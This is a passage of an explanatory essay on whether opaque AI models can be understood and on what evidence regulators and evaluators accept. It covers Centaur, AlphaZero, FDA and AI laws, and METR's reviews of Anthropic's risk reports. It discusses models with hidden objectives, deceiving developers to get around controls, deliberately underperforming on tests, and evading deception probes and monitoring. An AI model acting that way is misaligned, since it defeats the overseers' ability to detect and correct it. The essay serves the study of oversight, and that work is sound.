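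The order to choose J is a less convincing test than it seems. Centaur was meant to predict people's choices, and the person in the record that followed was plainly not obeying the order, so a good predictor could reasonably ignore it. The test with only the key presses is harder to dismiss. If a model can beat the specialised models without knowing what the choices were about, it may be using habits such as repeating or alternating keys. People do have those habits, but knowing about them does little to explain how people weigh rewards.

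Centaur did significantly better with the full text, so it used some of the information there. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks do not refute the wider research programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues had already criticized Centaur more broadly in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that the tests were too easy, and that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment changes slightly or the instructions are absurd. Science (2025) reports that critics found it could recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. A model of human memory should reproduce such limits, because they are among the best evidence about how memory works.

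Even a model that passed these tests would not satisfy Bowers and his colleagues, who say that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explain why by contrasting Centaur with older theories of the mind, which propose specific mechanisms of memory and learning and therefore rule some results out. For instance, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce that result as easily as the real one, and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity.

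This criticism is fair to the method but less fair to the finished model. The same training would presumably also work on data from imaginary people with the opposite habits. But when Binz and colleagues checked whether Centaur could also predict an artificial player in some economic games, it was right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when predicting human players. So the trained model contains information specific to people, but nobody has yet stated what it is.

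*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that another language model, Llama Maverick, predicts nearly as well, with no statistically significant difference. The paper treats good prediction as evidence of competence, which a model can have without using the same mechanism as people.

Centaur may be most useful to psychology as a tool for finding better explanations. In one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This readable rule fitted the choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur did. Among the choices that only Centaur had predicted, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against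 the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted average of the two strategies, and it then fitted as well as Centaur. This is the approach Breiman recommended, using an opaque model to find out how much of the behaviour is predictable and improving a readable theory until it predicts as well.

### Whether an opaque model can provide understanding

The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives a general argument for using opaque models in this way in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). Scientists already learn from models without knowing every detail of how they run. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling used a model to show that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if each household only mildly prefers neighbours like itself. People can understand this result without knowing how the simulation was coded.

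Sullivan thinks the real obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. Dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to what they know. She contrasts this with a network that supposedly detected sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if its answers were accurate, scientists had little independent evidence about why the two should be connected, and the network might have picked up on grooming or the style of the photograph.

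Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that her conclusion depends on what "understanding" means. They accept that an opaque network can give people a better understanding of a subject, in a weak sense of the word. But they argue that if understanding requires being able to explain the subject, not knowing how the network works limits what people can learn from it.

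Schelling's model supports the reply. People who don't know the code still know the rule each household follows, and the explanation depends on that rule. Nobody knows the corresponding rule for the network that classifies moles. Sullivan is right that further evidence about skin could fill the gap, but much of the explanation would then come from that evidence, while the network would help researchers decide where to look. Centaur played the same role in the study of expert ratings.

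### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Some researchers have tried to extract knowledge from a system's internals. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became much stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players did not already have.

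They began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they recorded the network's activations z⁺ along the preferred line and z⁻ along the rejected one. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Such a direction might represent an idea that guided the choice, or it might be meaningless. To check, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where the direction was strongly active. They kept the direction only if this training helped the weaker version find the right moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded ideas that were at least as characteristic of human games as of AlphaZero's.

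Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, then tried new ones based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is a rare case of knowledge passing from a network's internals to human experts, but the evidence is limited. Each grandmaster solved only a few positions, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen another way. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero and did not test whether the players won more games.

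People can learn a good deal from game-playing programs without studying their internals. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, and they played more moves nobody had tried before. They had mostly studied the programs' games and recommended moves. Studying the internals might still help people find ideas that are hard to spot in ordinary games, which was Schut and colleagues' aim, but nobody has measured how much more human players learn that way.

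### When prediction is enough

Most people who use AI want a correct answer or a job done. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use these predictions to plan experiments, although they don't show how the protein folds. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Likewise, a computer can check that a proof is valid even if no mathematician can yet say why the theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to withhold such results until someone could explain them.

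But a researcher looking for a new treatment needs to know what causes the disease, and a reliable diagnosis doesn't establish that. A good predictor can help, as Breiman's random forest did, but the researcher still has to work out the cause.

The other common reply, which a commenter made to Leo Gao, is that a complete explanation would be too large for anyone to hold in mind. Reading Centaur's 70 billion original weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years. But a short explanation can sometimes cover a vast number of parts. Norvig's example is the law that relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume, which gives insight that tracking every molecule would not. The law works because the molecules behave alike and their differences average out. A language model's knowledge that Austin is the capital of Texas does not average out with its knowledge of French verbs,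 so much of any complete explanation of the model would probably be a long list of facts.

A scientist could leave that list in the computer and still want to know how the model looks facts up and combines them. Similarly, no biologist knows what every human gene does, but biologists understand how cells read genes in general and can investigate a particular gene when they need to. Researchers don't yet know whether large networks have general mechanisms simple enough to learn in this way. The clock arithmetic is encouraging, but it comes from a network with one narrow task.

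## What laws, evaluators and companies accept as evidence

Hospitals, banks and governments have to decide which AI systems people may use, and on what evidence, before anyone knows whether large networks have simple general mechanisms. Medicine and banking have dealt with opaque models for years, and their rules mostly require good tests on a narrowly defined task. Recent AI laws cover much broader systems and more serious dangers, and some critics think governments now rely on tests for claims no test can support.

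### Medical devices and bank models

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The agency considered a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of the others. The FDA in effect limited the program to the conditions in which it had been shown to work. The authorisation covered one model of camera and excluded pregnant women, whose eye disease can worsen quickly, and patients who had already had certain eye treatments.

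American law treats explanation partly as a substitute for official review. Since 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption. The law allows black boxes, but their makers have to satisfy the FDA.

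A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new review. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve specific changes in advance, under a plan that includes how the manufacturer will test them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices describe the model and its training data and report its performance for relevant groups of patients. A manufacturer could do all of this without knowing what the network computes.

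American bank regulators went somewhat further in 2011, in guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans. They expected banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, compare its forecasts with what actually happened, and keep monitoring it. When a supplier kept its code secret, the regulators accepted that banks might have to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models. An examiner can judge the design of a simple credit model by asking why each variable is there, but a neural network's design reveals little about the rule it has learned, so checks on its behaviour matter more.

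A federal rule called Regulation B gives rejected loan applicants a separate right to the specific main reasons for the decision. Failing to reach the required score does not count as a reason, and the reasons given must be factors that actually affected the decision. A lender with an opaque model therefore needs a reliable way to identify those factors, which is difficult when attribution methods disagree.

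### What the AI laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most powerful ones. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They don't have to explain how the model works. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself and to request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. This access could include the model's weights and activations, but the Commission doesn't have to examine them.

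The Act has different rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that human overseers can correctly interpret the output. Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that the Act doesn't define how faithful an interpretation has to be. A developer might be able to comply by supplying heatmaps, even though some heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

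California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers don't have to prove that a model would never deceive anyone.

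New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Auditors will need specific claims to check, but Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

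### Matching the evidence to the claim

Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, argue that the right evidence depends on the claim. If a developer says a model can write working code, a test can show it doing so. If the claim is that error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points, a tester can measure the difference. But a test cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one would pass too. The paper summarises the match as follows:

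| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability, though needed to establish the last two claims, is still too immature to do so by itself. They call a safety claim fragile if independent people cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though a fragile claim may still be true.

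The table leaves out claims that a model lacks an ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. These fall between the other cases. A low score may only mean that the model deliberately underperformed or was prompted poorly, but testers can try to bring out the ability through further training, and each serious attempt that fails makes the claim more credible. Testers have no equally direct way to bring out a hidden objective.

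### Comparing the laws with what outsiders can check

Seth and Sankarapu then compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they estimate what access to a model someone would need to check the claims, and whether independent evaluators usually have it. Some of their judgements are:

| Law or guideline | Evidence accepted | Can outsiders check the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Tests and documents | Partly |
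| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents and some access close to the weights | No |
| California SB 53 | Tests and documents | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Tests and documents | Partly |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Tests and documents | Partly |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Tests | Partly |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Tests | Yes for measurable claims, partly for others |

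Singapore gets the highest rating because its testing toolkit, AI Verify, mostly covers properties that a test can measure, such as bias and robustness. The rating reflects modest claims rather than deeper access to the models.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings depend heavily on their own judgement. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. California's SB 53 and the South Korean law accept the same kinds of evidence but receive different ratings. Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 lower because they think its required risk assessments assume that developers can show their models have no hidden objectives. The law's actual requirement is weaker, since developers must describe and publish their assessments. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per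 violation.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the possibility that the gap is partly deliberate. Regulators often require a company to document its precautions because nobody can verify the outcome directly. Officials can check whether a company followed its published framework, which is useful even if the framework can't prove the model safe. On this reading, the mistake is to treat compliance as proof that the danger is absent. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state which claims tests can and can't support, a recommendation that doesn't depend on their ratings.

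### A proposed trial of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu also propose a voluntary pilot in which outside evaluators would check evidence from a model's internals. The developer first makes a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It then supplies ordinary refusal rates and three further kinds of evidence, each with a minimum standard that an independent body fixes in advance:

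- **A probe** must recognise the relevant requests, or another property named in the claim, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on held-out examples that include attempts at concealment.
- **A causal intervention** must identify components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- **A comparison of the model before and after safety training** must show that the internal feature became stronger during that training.

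The evaluators would reproduce the results on secure computers that keep the weights secret. They would have a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on a single powerful AI chip, and would publish the outcome whether or not the check succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller interventions are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Secure computers can't yet handle the full procedure for models with more than 400 billion.

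Requiring a specific claim makes the pilot practical but limits what it could show. Evaluators can collect requests for help with weapons and label them correctly, but they cannot collect labelled examples of a new model pursuing a hidden objective if they don't know whether it has one. The pilot could therefore strengthen the evidence for a claim that tests already support fairly well, while leaving the hardest claims unresolved. The 0.95 threshold comes from research on the deception probes that later missed one of the two sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' contest.

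Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to the pilot is that it might replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. A probe can give the same result every time and still detect the wrong thing, and developers could train a model to produce the expected internal pattern without relying on that pattern. Seth and Sankarapu reply that three methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. They address the objection that interpretability is too immature by keeping the pilot voluntary.

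Others would rely on controls, which limit what a model can do even if it has harmful objectives. For example, a company could require a person to approve every change the model makes to important software. Seth and Sankarapu consider controls complementary, because they reduce the harm a hidden objective could cause but don't show whether the model has one.

They say they would change their minds if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. They would also change their minds if, in that time, pilots showed that internal evidence is no better than well-designed tests at separating well-behaved models from cleverly misaligned ones, or if oversight bodies regularly accepted documented procedures as sufficient evidence that catastrophic risks are absent.

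The second result would be the most informative. AuditBench, in which the best tools were behavioural, is already weak evidence for it, though only for planted faults. The first would be hard to establish, because nobody can count the hidden objectives that evaluators missed. The third would show what regulators are willing to accept, but they could be wrong.

### The comparison with aviation and medicine

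Many defenders of behavioural evidence want developers to present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides each large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Tests can then put limits on the probability of failure, and supporters say regulators in aviation and medicine already act on such limits without demanding certainty.

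Seth and Sankarapu agree about measurable claims. For hidden objectives and deception, they reply that aircraft and medical devices fail in ways that are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. IDx-DR, for example, receives photographs from one type of camera and gives one of a few answers, which leaves it no opportunity to pursue a plan. People can ask a general chatbot about anything and may connect it to their email or bank account.

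Aviation, too, requires evidence about the internals of software as well as its behaviour. Under the standard for the most critical flight software, engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. These checks let them find code that serves no stated purpose, even if it has never caused a failure. No comparable procedure exists for the weights of a neural network. Aviation's standard therefore supports the use of structured arguments, but not the view that tests alone are enough.

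The case for relying on behavioural tests is much stronger for AI systems with a narrow job. A hospital can specify which scanner and which patients a system is used with, and send any unusual image to a doctor. Seth and Sankarapu's argument gives little reason to demand evidence about such a system's internals.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published a long safety argument of this kind, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and alignment test results. Several of these arguments support only weaker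 conclusions, such as "somewhat unlikely".

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a fault, which means odds of 1 to 9. Two pieces of evidence are each three times as likely if the model is sound. Then

odds after = (1/9) × (1/3) × (1/3) = 1/81

so the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. If the second piece merely repeats the first, the odds are only 1 to 27 and the chance is 3.6 per cent. Experience with earlier models may depend partly on the same sorts of test as the current assessment, so a fault that those tests miss could weaken both arguments.

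In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

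METR could agree that the models probably lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the evidence didn't establish that they had no inclination to. The reassurance from limited ability will also weaken as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up its own development, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had become too easy to measure further progress.

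In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

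### What outside assessors can now see

Anthropic has since offered much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

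Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its terms:

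| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved training versions, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, with the aim of finding and fixing faults | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
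| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A few models, their full written reasoning, and transcripts |

Most of this is access to company information rather than to the model's internals. It can still greatly improve behavioural evidence, because an assessor who sees the training data and the discarded test results can tell whether a model was trained on similar tests, or whether the company published only its best scores. But neither these materials nor a model's written reasoning directly shows the computation that produced an answer. Apollo and METR can study saved versions of a model, but they may not be able to read its activations.

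The assessors face other restrictions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can publicly say which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

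Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. In December, EconoTimes reported a warning from Nightingale researchers that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

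Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well help OpenAI find and fix faults, but it is not primarily an independent check on OpenAI's claims about its models.
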